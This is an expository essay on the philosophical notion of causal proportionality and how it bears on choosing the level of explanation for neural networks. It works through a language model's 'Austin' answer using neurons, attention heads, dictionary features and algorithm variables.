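# Proportionality and the choice of explanatory grain for neural networks

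## Causes, variables and the parts of a network

In causal explanation, proportionality requires that the description of a cause be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992, and James Woodward later built it into his general theory of causal explanation. It matters for neural networks because anyone who explains what a network does must pick a level of description. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training on data. Its behaviour depends on single units, larger blocks of units, patterns across thousands of units, and the steps of the procedure they jointly carry out.

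A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model continues with "Austin". Researchers have explained completions of this kind in at least four ways.

One explanation cites a single neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 such questions about state capitals and rescaled the activity of neuron 8079 in layer 23. For most of the questions, this change alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

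Another explanation cites attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested Pythia 12B on easier, one-step sentences such as "The capital of France is". They identified the heads whose parameters link countries to capitals and set their output to zero. Accuracy fell from 97% to zero. When they removed randomly chosen heads instead, it fell only to 95%.

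*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the Dallas sentence in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that a second network learned to pick out inside the model. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The remaining explanation cites a variable in a short algorithm that finds the state containing the city and then looks up that state's capital. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) replaced Texas with California in Gemma-3-4B-it's computation at the word "Dallas". Replacements of this kind produced the new state's capital 92% of the time across 40 pairs of US cities.

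So the model output "Austin" because a certain neuron was active, because certain heads were working, because the Texas features were on, and because the state variable had the value Texas. The evidence for these four explanations comes from more than one model, and the result on heads concerns an easier task, but we can safely imagine one model of which all four are true.

### Interventions

All four count as causes under interventionism, the theory of causation that Woodward developed. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) gives its minimal form: X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, some possible intervention on X changes Y. An intervention sets X directly, so that any change in Y comes only through X. Tickling causes laughter on this account because, in some circumstances (the person is neither comatose nor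 furious), starting or stopping the tickling starts or stops the laughter.

The word "some" means that a single effective intervention in a single background is enough to make X a cause of Y. The neuron in Llama would therefore be a cause of the answer even if rescaling it had worked on only one of the 50 questions. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, add the stricter notion of a direct cause, where the intervention on X must change Y, or the probabilities of Y, while every other variable stays fixed.

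Networks suit this theory unusually well because a researcher can set almost any internal number and rerun the rest of the computation. The theory also extends to algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation in which a computational model picks out the relevant causal structure, though some philosophers reject this view.

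Finding information inside a network is a weaker result than finding a cause. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Zahedi and colleagues found an example in Gemma. They could decode "Texas" from the model's activity at "Dallas" and, from layer 23 onwards, at the last word of the prompt too. But when they swapped one US state for another at the last word, the new state's capital appeared for at most 8% of the US pairs.

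### Variables and their values

On the Dallas sentence, that swap at the last word did change the model's answer, to "California". Whether the state at the last word is a cause therefore depends on what Y is. If Y has the values "Austin" and "any other word", the swap changes Y, but if the values are "Austin" and "Sacramento", the swap does not take Y from one to the other.

For interventionists, causal relations hold between variables. Anything can be a variable if it has at least two values, meaning two different ways it could be, and the values need not be natural or interesting. The neuron's variable takes values on a continuous scale. For the heads, the experiment compared two values, working and zeroed. The state variable has fifty values if it covers only US states.

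On this account, an explanation of an event consists of a true generalisation about how interventions on X change Y, together with the value X actually had. For example, the model produced "Austin" because changing the state represented at "Dallas" changes which capital it produces, and the state represented there was Texas. Explanations of this form answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. An explanation that cites the state variable shows what the model would have produced had the state been California or Georgia, while one that cites the neuron shows whether the model would have named a capital at all.

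Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the usual measure of such an effect. Let m be some quantity computed from the output, x the input, and z an internal variable with the natural value z₁. The indirect effect of changing z to z₂ is

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks an intervention. In one run of the Dallas sentence, Zahedi and colleagues report 92% probability for "Austin" before the swap and 89% for "Sacramento" after it. "Austin" can then have kept 11% at most, so with m as the probability of "Austin" the indirect effect is at least 81 percentage points.

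Variables also differ in grain, which is how finely they divide the possible states of a system. Philosophers call a general property, such as red, a determinable, and a specific way of having it, such as scarlet, a determinate. An activation of exactly 3.2 is a determinate of the determinable "activation above zero". Anything that has a determinate also has its determinable, but not vice versa.

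### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B-it it has 2,560 numbers per token and passes through 34 layers, each of which adds its own output to it:

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾.

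Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream at a token after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what attention adds, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input.

Attention moves information between tokens, and each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the value vectors. One set of parameters determines where a head takes information from, and another determines what it writes into the residual stream. Elhelo and Geva identified their country-to-capital heads from the second set alone, without running the model.

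The MLP works on each token separately. Roughly, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of a layer's output. Neurons, heads and layers are all components, which are parts that the architecture fixes before training.

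A network's components may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … .

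For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of h with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The negative readings are interference from the overlap between directions, and a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the input exactly. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the same decoder recovers the right two features at half their true strength. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together. The first neuron is polysemantic because its activation, f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, depends on all three features.

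Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a dictionary feature, and people label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a related network, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. Neither kind of network copies the original perfectly. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published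 cases are successes. The swap from Texas to California is therefore better evidence than the label on the features, because it was an intervention on Claude itself.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out a further ambiguity in "feature" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The word sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes the thing in the world that the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A dictionary feature is the internal item, and only the internal item can be a cause of the output.

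A circuit is a subgraph of a network's parts and connections, proposed as the explanation of a behaviour. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in which "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "Austin" together with "capital" features. They also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for the same question in Llama and selected 23 whose descriptions made sense to them. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with features. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but steering the "state" group did not. On a larger set of questions, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an automatic method that found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases. Suppressing those features made the right answer less probable.

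These results come from a few kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a part by setting its activation to zero or to an average, and steering scales an activation up or down or adds a direction to it. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zahedi and colleagues copied the vector at the city's token from a prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas. This changed the answer when they did it at any layer up to 24, but had no effect from layer 25 onward, because later tokens already carried the relevant information by then. The state at the city token is therefore a cause of the answer only in the earlier layers, and a careful explanation specifies the layer as well as the token.

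### How rival explanations differ

Two explanations of the same event don't always compete. To tell whether they do, Franklin-Hall asks whether the variables they cite can vary independently. Suppose an angry driver crashes on a wet road, and that either a dry road or a calm driver would have prevented the crash. Road and mood are distinct variables because all four combinations of wet or dry with angry or calm are possible. Suppose instead that one person attributes the crash to the car going 50 mph rather than 20, and another to its going over 30 mph rather than 30 or less. These variables are constrained, because a car can't travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30. Both describe the car's speed, one finely and the other coarsely, and 50 mph is a determinate of "over 30 mph".

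Franklin-Hall distinguishes this coarse-fine contrast from another that people also call a difference of level. When a driver presses the pedal and the car accelerates, a macro explanation only relates the input to the output, while a micro explanation describes how the engine's parts produce the acceleration. The micro explanation lets us answer every question the macro one does, as well as questions about what would happen if the engine failed, so interventionists who value such answers have no reason to prefer the macro explanation. In a network, the most detailed micro explanation is a full record of the computation on one input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that this record amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output, but is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

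Woodward formulated proportionality for contrasts between coarse and fine, such as "over 30 mph" and 50 mph. It does not directly apply to the contrast between the wet road and the angry driver, or between the pedal and the engine.

Most pairs among the four explanations of "Austin" fall outside it too. The neuron and the state variable are distinct, like the road and the driver. The results so far suggest that setting the state to Texas or California would yield "Austin" or "Sacramento" if the neuron is left alone, and "Texas" or "California" if it is suppressed. The heads and the dictionary features are also distinct, because the transcoder replaces only the MLP layers and takes the attention patterns as given.

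A result in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is evidence against treating a head as a fine-grained version of an algorithm variable. The test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which a model should complete with "Mary". Four heads carry two signals about the repeated name, its identity and its position, and each signal matched features inside the heads better than it matched whole heads. When one head carries parts of two variables, its state is not a determinate of either.

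The Texas features and the state variable come closest to a coarse-fine pair. If every pattern of feature activity fixes exactly one value of the variable, then each pattern that fixes the value Texas is a determinate of "the state is Texas". Whether such a mapping holds in a real network is an empirical question. Researchers test it through causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one.

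The experiment on Gemma contains a cleaner pair of variables. The whole vector at "Dallas", which has 2,560 dimensions, is a very fine variable, and the U.S. state it encodes is a coarse one. Copying the whole vector from the Oakland prompt redirected the answer about as often as swapping only the state, although the copy also included everything else the model had computed at that token.

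## What it means for a cause to be proportional to its effect

If swapping the state alone has about the same effect as copying the whole vector, an explanation of "Austin" can apparently leave out most of the vector. Yablo's argument that it should leave this out begins with the example of a pigeon.

Sophie the pigeon has learned to peck only at red things. An experimenter shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The triangle is scarlet, red and coloured, and we could cite any of these properties as the cause of her peck. "Red" seems about right. "Scarlet" seems too specific, because she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" seems too general, because she would have ignored a green one.

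Yablo used the example in his 1992 paper "Mental Causation" to answer the exclusion argument. According to that argument, a state of the brain already guarantees that a person winces, so the pain that accompanies it makes no causal contribution. Yablo replies in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* that we don't reason this way about pigeons. Even if a bird responds only to crimson, we don't conclude that the redness of a crimson patch made no difference. If pain is related to the brain state as red is to scarlet, and the person would still have winced had a different brain state realised the pain, then the pain is the better candidate for the cause. The same idea supports the autonomy of the special sciences, the view that fields such as biology and psychology can give better explanations than fundamental physics. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* illustrates it with Hilary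 Putnam's example of a square peg that does not fit a round hole because of their shapes, whatever the exact arrangement of the particles. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that defenders of mental causes and of the special sciences should rely on something other than proportionality.

### Yablo's definition

Yablo's classic definition comes from 1997. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the competing theories, breaks it into four steps:

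1. C *screens off* C* from E if E would still have occurred had C occurred without C*.
2. C is *enough* for E if C screens off all its determinates from E.
3. C is *required* for E if none of C's determinables screens it off from E.
4. C is *proportional* to E if it is both enough and required.

His 1992 version had two further conditions, but they appear to be redundant.

The triangle's being red is both enough and required for Sophie's pecking. If the triangle had been red without being scarlet, it would have been some other shade of red, and Sophie would still have pecked. The same holds for every other determinate of red, so red is enough. The determinable of red is being coloured. If the triangle had been coloured without being red, it would have been green or blue, say, and Sophie would not have pecked. Being coloured therefore doesn't screen off being red, so red is required.

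Scarlet is enough, because any shade of scarlet would have had the same effect, but it isn't required, because red screens it off. Being coloured isn't enough, because it fails to screen off being red.

The experiment on Gemma comes close to testing whether a state is enough. Swapping only the state combined California with everything else the model had computed at "Dallas", while copying the whole vector combined it with everything else computed at "Oakland". The two worked about equally often, so changing the rest of the vector made little difference once the state was California, as we would expect if the state screens off the rest. This is modest evidence, because it compares only two versions of "the rest" for each pair of cities. The state also seems to be required. A more general fact, such as that the vector represents some US state, would not have been enough to produce "Sacramento"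 rather than "Austin".

Strictly speaking, the whole vector is more like a conjunction (the state is California *and* the rest is such and such) than a shade of red. Yablo's later paper covers this case by using parts instead of determinables. An event's parts, in his sense, include its determinables and, if it is a conjunction, its conjuncts. A proportional cause screens off everything it is part of, and none of its parts screens it off. If Sophie sees a red triangle, its being red screens off its being red and triangular, because she would have pecked at a red circle too.

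We need some limit on what counts as a determinate. Suppose we said that C* is a determinate of C whenever C* cannot occur without C. Then "the triangle was red and Sophie saw it" would be a determinate of "the triangle was red". But if the triangle had been red and Sophie had not seen it, she would not have pecked. The triangle's being red would therefore not be enough for her pecking, and no other cause that works through a later event would be enough for its effect. One remedy that *Part I* discusses is to compare only events that belong to the same place and time. In a transformer, this would mean the same token and the same layer. The state at "Dallas" affects the answer through later tokens, which should not disqualify it as a proportional cause.

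Yablo gives a more general argument for keeping the comparison narrow. Imagine a stronger principle, which he calls superproportionality, on which a cause has to screen off every rival candidate and no rival may screen it off. Suppose that each candidate has an even chance of screening off each of the others, and treat all the comparisons as independent. A given candidate survives one comparison with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. With n candidates, the probability that none of them survives is

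(1 − (¼)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

The chance that none of the candidates counts as a cause is 56% for two candidates and 94% for four, which is the number of explanations of "Austin" in the Dallas example. Any odds other than even ones make that chance higher. The calculation is crude, as Yablo admits, but it shows why we should not expect to use proportionality to choose among a neuron, a set of heads and a state variable. If all of them had to compete, probably none would count as a cause.

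### Three other definitions

Michael Strevens starts from causal sufficiency. On this approach, a proportional cause is a maximally general sufficient cause, meaning that it suffices for the effect and no determinable of it does. The triangle's being scarlet suffices for Sophie's peck, but so does its being red, so scarlet is not maximally general. Being coloured doesn't suffice, so red is the proportional cause. Strevens himself uses models instead of determinables, starting with a detailed causal model that guarantees the effect and removing detail for as long as the guarantee holds.

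Christian List and Peter Menzies do without determinables altogether. For them, C is proportional to E if two conditionals are true:

- if C had occurred, E would have occurred (C is sufficient);
- if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred (C is necessary).

Red meets both conditions, but scarlet fails the second. If the triangle had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked.

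"Coloured" should fail the first condition, but it passes on a common rule for such conditionals. The rule considers, of the situations in which C occurs, those most similar to the actual one. If C actually occurred, the most similar situation is the actual one. "If the triangle had been coloured, Sophie would have pecked" is then true merely because the triangle was coloured and Sophie pecked. List and Menzies therefore weaken the rule. They require E to occur in all the *relevant* situations in which C occurs, including the actual situation and others. A green triangle is coloured and Sophie doesn't peck at it, so if green triangles are relevant, being coloured is not sufficient.

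Woodward's condition (P), from 2010, applies to variables. It concerns the pattern of dependence between the states of the cause and the states of the effect when we intervene on the cause. Ideally, the description of the cause should

(a) convey accurate information about the conditions under which each alternative state of the effect would occur, and

(b) convey only such information, so that it does not distinguish states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

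The effect here is a variable with two values, pecking and not pecking. The problem with "scarlet" as a cause depends on which variable it is a value of. The variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails clause (a), because "not scarlet" covers both crimson, which makes Sophie peck, and green, which doesn't. A variable with a separate value for every shade satisfies clause (a), since anyone who knows the shade knows whether Sophie will peck, but it fails clause (b), because changing scarlet to crimson doesn't affect whether she pecks. The variable with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies both clauses.

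An exact activation vector, like an exact shade, gives all the information about the output that any coarser description of that vector could, so any objection to it must rest on clause (b). Clause (b) is therefore the important one for neural networks, but Woodward's later revision of the condition no longer requires it.

(P) is an ideal that a variable can meet more or less closely, whereas the other three definitions are all-or-nothing. *Part I* divides clause (a) into accuracy about the situations a variable covers and exhaustivity, which means covering all the relevant situations. If the cause variable has only the values "C" and "not C", it covers every situation and makes no superfluous distinctions, so only accuracy can vary. In that case, (P) amounts to List and Menzies' definition with degrees added.

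### Where the definitions disagree

All four definitions favour red when Sophie might see any colour. But suppose the experimenter owns only two cards, one scarlet and one green. If the card had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and Sophie would not have pecked. If these are the only relevant situations, being scarlet is necessary and sufficient for the peck, so scarlet is proportional on List and Menzies' definition, and so is red. Yablo's definition still rules scarlet out, because it depends on what Sophie would do if the card were red but not scarlet, even though the experimenter has no such card.

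List and Menzies could reply that a crimson card is relevant even if nobody owns one. *Part I* favours a notion of relevance this broad, and supports it with the example of a bridge that collapses when a bolt suddenly snaps. If a gradual snap would also have brought down the bridge, "suddenly" seems to be an irrelevant detail, even if the bolt would not have snapped at all had it not snapped suddenly. The reply restores the agreement with Yablo, but makes the verdict depend on a judgement about relevance that the definition does not supply.

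Experiments on networks often have the same limit as the experiment with two cards. Elhelo and Geva compared heads that were working normally with heads whose output was zero. This comparison shows that the heads matter, but it can't show how much of their normal activity matters, because no run changed only part of that activity.

Yablo and Strevens disagree about a different case. Suppose Sophie pecks at every red except crimson. The experimenter has cards of every colour and again shows her scarlet, but if the card had been red and not scarlet, it would have been vermilion, a very similar shade. Then red screens off scarlet, because she would still have pecked. Red also screens off vermilion and crimson, since the actual card was red without being either, and she pecked. Red is therefore both required and enough by Yablo's definition. But red is not sufficient in Strevens' sense, because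 crimson is red and Sophie doesn't peck at it. Scarlet is sufficient and nothing more general is, so scarlet is the proportional cause on Strevens' account.

This result holds only if "red other than crimson" is not a genuine property. If it is one, it is a determinate of red that red does not screen off, and it counts as the proportional cause under both definitions.

| Situation | Yablo | Strevens | List and Menzies | Woodward's (P) |
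|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie pecks at any red and might see any colour | red | red | red | red / not red |
| Sophie pecks at any red, but the only cards are scarlet and green | red | red | red and scarlet, if only these cards are relevant | red / not red and scarlet / not scarlet do equally well on these cards |
| Sophie pecks at any red except crimson | red | scarlet | red if crimson is not relevant, otherwise neither | red / not red is closer to the ideal, but not perfect |

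In the last row, "red / not red" gives the wrong prediction for one shade, while "scarlet / not scarlet" gives the wrong prediction for every other red that Sophie pecks at.

Real networks resemble the last row. The state swaps in Gemma did not always produce the expected capital. Some of these exceptions may have occurred because the swap set the state variable imperfectly, but if even a few are real, the state does not strictly guarantee the answer. Under a theory like Strevens', we would then have to add detail until the exceptions disappeared, perhaps until we were citing something close to the whole vector. With a condition that comes in degrees, we can keep the state variable and report how often it fails. This is a good reason to prefer Woodward's type of definition for networks, whatever its other problems.

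### What is wrong with citing scarlet

Suppose someone says that Sophie pecked because the triangle was scarlet. Philosophers who agree that "red" would have been better disagree about why.

List and Menzies hold that the triangle's being scarlet did not cause the peck, because they take proportionality to be a condition on causation itself. Strevens also takes this view. *Part I* notes that philosophers often discuss the view but rarely endorse it. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, describes one of the main objections, which is that many causal statements that seem acceptable in ordinary life cite causes that are not proportional to their effects. Touborg thinks defenders can answer this by making proportionality relative to a domain of events, an idea already present in Yablo's early work.

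Woodward and Brad Weslake hold instead that the statement about scarlet is true but explains less than it could. Interventionists more or less have to accept that it is true. On their minimal definition, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, and replacing the scarlet triangle with a green one does stop Sophie from pecking. The statement about red is a better explanation because it specifies more precisely when she would and wouldn't peck.

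A third group locates the fault in what the speaker suggests. Thomas Bontly appeals to Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. Someone who says "scarlet" therefore suggests that the shade mattered, which is false even if the statement itself is true. Cei Maslen doubts that the more specific statement gives more information. If causes have to suffice for their effects, then saying "red" implies that any red would have produced the effect, and saying "scarlet" doesn't. Maslen proposes that causal statements contain a hidden contrast. "Scarlet rather than green" is correct, but the word "scarlet" suggests the contrast "scarlet rather than crimson", which is incorrect.

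These views lead to different criticisms of the claim that an exact activation vector caused the output "Austin". On the first view, the claim is false. On the second, it is true but a poor explanation. On the third, the speaker only needs to add what the vector is being compared with, such as the vector from the Oakland prompt.

The third view deals less well with descriptions that are too general. "Sophie pecked because the triangle was coloured" suggests the contrast "coloured rather than colourless", and that contrast is correct, so the speaker has misled nobody. Maslen accepts this consequence and denies that there is any general preference for causes that are specific enough. But an explanation of why a model answered "Austin" is defective if it says only that the model represented some US state. On Woodward and Weslake's view, it is defective because it doesn't tell us which capital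 the model would produce. Their view is therefore the most useful of the three for judging explanations of networks, and it requires no change to the interventionist definition of a cause.

Philosophers disagree about Yablo's own position. *Part I* notes that they sometimes attribute to him the view that causation requires proportionality, and his later paper does state the principle in the form "c causes e only if". But in "Mental Causation" (1992) he denied that proportionality is strictly necessary for causation, so *Part I* is right to call the attribution a mistake, at least about that text. He wrote there that, of two candidate causes, "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". In 2003 he added that we should weigh proportionality against naturalness, which is roughly how well a description matches the real divisions in the world. A less proportional candidate can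 therefore still be the better one overall. Yablo did think, unlike Woodward, that proportionality helps to settle which event is the cause and not only which explanation is better.

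## Objections to proportionality and the repairs

Woodward's condition (P) ranks variables, and interventionists let almost anything be a variable. Franklin-Hall argues that this freedom defeats the condition, because she can construct a variable that meets any requirement its defenders add and still gives a bad explanation.

### Too many variables

She begins with a colour variable with only two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable gives accurate information about both outcomes, as clause (a) of (P) requires, even though it leaves out every other colour the target could have been. Every change in the variable changes the outcome, so it also meets clause (b). (P) therefore gives no reason to prefer "red / not red".

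The trick works for any event. One value of the variable is the actual circumstances, in as much detail as we like, and the other is some equally detailed circumstances in which the event would not have happened. Activation patching often has this form, as when researchers copied Gemma's whole vector from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt. A variable whose only values are those two vectors matches the two answers one-to-one, so by (P) it explains "Austin" as well as the state variable does.

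Franklin-Hall reads clause (a) as requiring only accuracy. If it also requires exhaustivity, "red / not red" is better than "scarlet / cyan", because it also covers crimson and green. But Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. A lumped variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers still more possibilities and corresponds to pecking just as well, so it is better than "red / not red" by the standard of exhaustivity. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they are so general that they reveal very little about what actually happened.

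The problem extends beyond the pigeon example, since most effects can come about in several ways. An ecologist might explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers the season before. If exhaustivity is a virtue, the ecologist should instead say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, and so on.

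Woodward recognises another virtue, stability, that might favour more specific explanations. A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Red targets make Sophie peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from her eyes are intact, while food may work only if moving air carries its smell. The lumped variable includes both red targets and food, so its relation to pecking depends on all of these conditions and is less stable than that of red alone.

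Franklin-Hall responds by building the conditions into the variable. One value lists every complete set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck ("a red target in good light with intact nerves, or food with enough moving air, or …"), and the other covers everything else. The two values correspond exactly to pecking and not pecking, cover every possibility and leave no background conditions to change, so the variable's relationship to pecking is as stable as the laws of physics. But the variable is nearly worthless as an explanation. Franklin-Hall compares it with Molière's joke about explaining opium's effects by its "dormitive virtue", and remarks that, by interventionist standards, part of what is wrong with that explanation must be that it included too much.

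We can easily do the same to a network by dividing all possible states of the residual stream after layer 20, across all the tokens, into those from which the later layers produce "Austin" and those from which they produce something else. The resulting variable is proportional, exhaustive and stable, but citing it amounts to saying that the model answered "Austin" because it was in a state that leads to "Austin". Researchers risk similarly trivial explanations when they don't restrict how an algorithm's variables may map onto activations.

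She thinks interventionism needs a further limit on which variables it allows. One option is to allow only natural properties, but she suspects that philosophers would identify these by looking at which variables scientists use, and so would describe scientific practice without justifying it. Another option, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that we can currently manipulate. She objects that the right explanation would then depend on which tools people have. Campbell's limit would also exclude very little in a neural network, because researchers can set almost any combination of activations.

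### A function that is not one-to-one

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober have a simpler objection. Suppose Y depends on X through a function F, where F(3) = F(22) = 6 and no other value of X gives 6. X is 3, so Y is 6. Changing X from 3 to 22 makes no difference to Y, so X violates clause (b). If proportionality were necessary for causation, X's being 3 would not have caused Y to be 6, which is absurd.

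Clause (b) is also too strict as a standard for explanations. If we ignore air resistance, a ball thrown at 30 degrees lands as far away as one thrown at the same speed at 60 degrees. This doesn't make the angle a poor variable for explaining the distance, and saying that the ball left at "30 or 60 degrees" wouldn't improve the explanation.

Shapiro and Sober's case therefore defeats any requirement that cause and effect match one-to-one. But Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that it removes every reason to prefer red to a list of shades, and this seems right. The word "red" can replace a long list of shades, whereas merging 3 and 22 barely shortens the description, because one still has to specify which two values go together.

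### Woodward's revision

In 2018 Woodward accepted that (P) was inadequate and replaced it with a condition he calls (P*). Suppose several causal claims use different variables to explain the same effect, and all meet the minimal interventionist condition. Under (P*), other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes, without implying any dependence that isn't there. We have to fix the effect in advance, because otherwise we can't say which dependencies count.

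"Scarlet / cyan" now counts as less proportional than red, because it leaves out what Sophie would do if she saw crimson or green. Shapiro and Sober's function satisfies the revised condition because F specifies exactly how Y depends on X, even though two values of X have the same effect.

The drawback of (P*) is that "red / not red" is no longer better than every finer variable. The variable with a separate value for every shade, which failed clause (b), represents the dependence just as fully. Woodward accepts this result. The finer variable is less economical but no worse by the standard of (P*), so proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that he thereby gives up trying to show that high-level explanations are better than those of fundamental physics.

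Woodward answers the lumped-variable objection by distinguishing several variables from several values of one variable. A cannonball can't have a mass of 10 kg and a mass of 20 kg at the same time, so these are two values of one variable. Colour and tickling are separate variables because, like the wet road and the angry driver, they can vary independently. Merging them loses information. If we blindfold Sophie, red targets no longer make her peck, but tickling still does. A causal graph can represent this only if colour, food, tickling and stimulation have separate arrows, so that we can delete one and keep the others. The separate variables are therefore the better choice under (P*).

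This reply works, and it also deals with the variable that lists complete circumstances, since lighting, nerves and colour can vary independently. It also deals with the division of a network's states into those that lead to "Austin" and those that don't. Researchers can change the residual stream at one token without changing it at the others in that layer, and the division doesn't show what would happen if they did.

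Franklin-Hall anticipated explanations with several variables and raised two difficulties for them. The first is that "scarlet / cyan" could belong to a set of variables that is exhaustive as a whole. But a target can't be scarlet and crimson at once, so by Woodward's test all the colours belong in a single variable. The second, more serious difficulty is that once we allow explanations with many variables, the most detailed one will beat the one that cites red, just as the full account of the engine beat the one that cited only the pedal. Woodward answers that finer variables often make no further difference, and that nobody can produce the most detailed explanations.

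### When finer detail is irrelevant

The relation he relies on is conditional irrelevance. Fine variables Y are irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on coarse variables X, if two things are true:

- some interventions on X change E, and so do some interventions on Y;
- once we have fixed X by intervention, no further intervention on Y that is compatible with the value of X changes E.

Suppose each fine state y determines a coarse state π(y) and an effect f(y). The second condition then requires that fine states with the same coarse state have the same effect, so that f(y) = g(π(y)) for some function g. In Sophie's case, y is the exact shade, π sorts shades into red and not red, and g maps red to pecking and not red to not pecking.

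Conditional irrelevance extends Yablo's notion of screening off to variables with any number of values. It requires that *all* the fine states that realise a coarse state have the same effect. This is much stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that different fine states can realise the same coarse state. The experiments on Gemma tested only a few of the vectors that encode California, so they are better evidence for multiple realisability than for conditional irrelevance.

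Finer details are probably rarely completely irrelevant. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* mentions that some physically possible ways of presenting a red target would eject a stray particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon. Woodward therefore accepts weaker versions of the condition, in which the finer details are irrelevant for almost all fine states, or for those likely to occur. Irrelevance also depends on the effect. Given the temperature and volume of a gas, the exact state of its molecules almost never matters to its pressure, but physicists need quantum mechanics to explain its specific heat.

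It is an empirical question whether even a weak version holds. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call its failure "model chaos", a situation in which we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Some of a network's behaviours could be like this. Any coarse explanation of them would then omit much of what they really depend on, and would rank correspondingly low under (P*).

### Explaining one event

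Woodward's reply to lumping addresses general claims about what makes pigeons peck. Blanchard thinks a list of everything that makes pigeons peck could be a good answer to the general question, but is a bad answer to the question of why Sophie pecked just now.

On his account, we explain an event by identifying interventions that would have changed it. Changing the target to cyan is one way of making it a colour other than red. The explanation that cites red therefore includes everything in the explanation that cites "scarlet rather than cyan" and adds other ways to prevent the peck.

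The lumped explanation is not related to the red one in this way. It implies that Sophie would not have pecked without a red target, food, tickling or stimulation, but not that changing the target's colour would have stopped her, because she might have pecked because someone tickled her. Blanchard concludes that covering more possibilities is valuable when they exclude those already covered, as crimson excludes scarlet. He sees no such reason to prefer the broader explanation when the possibilities could occur together, as red and tickling could.

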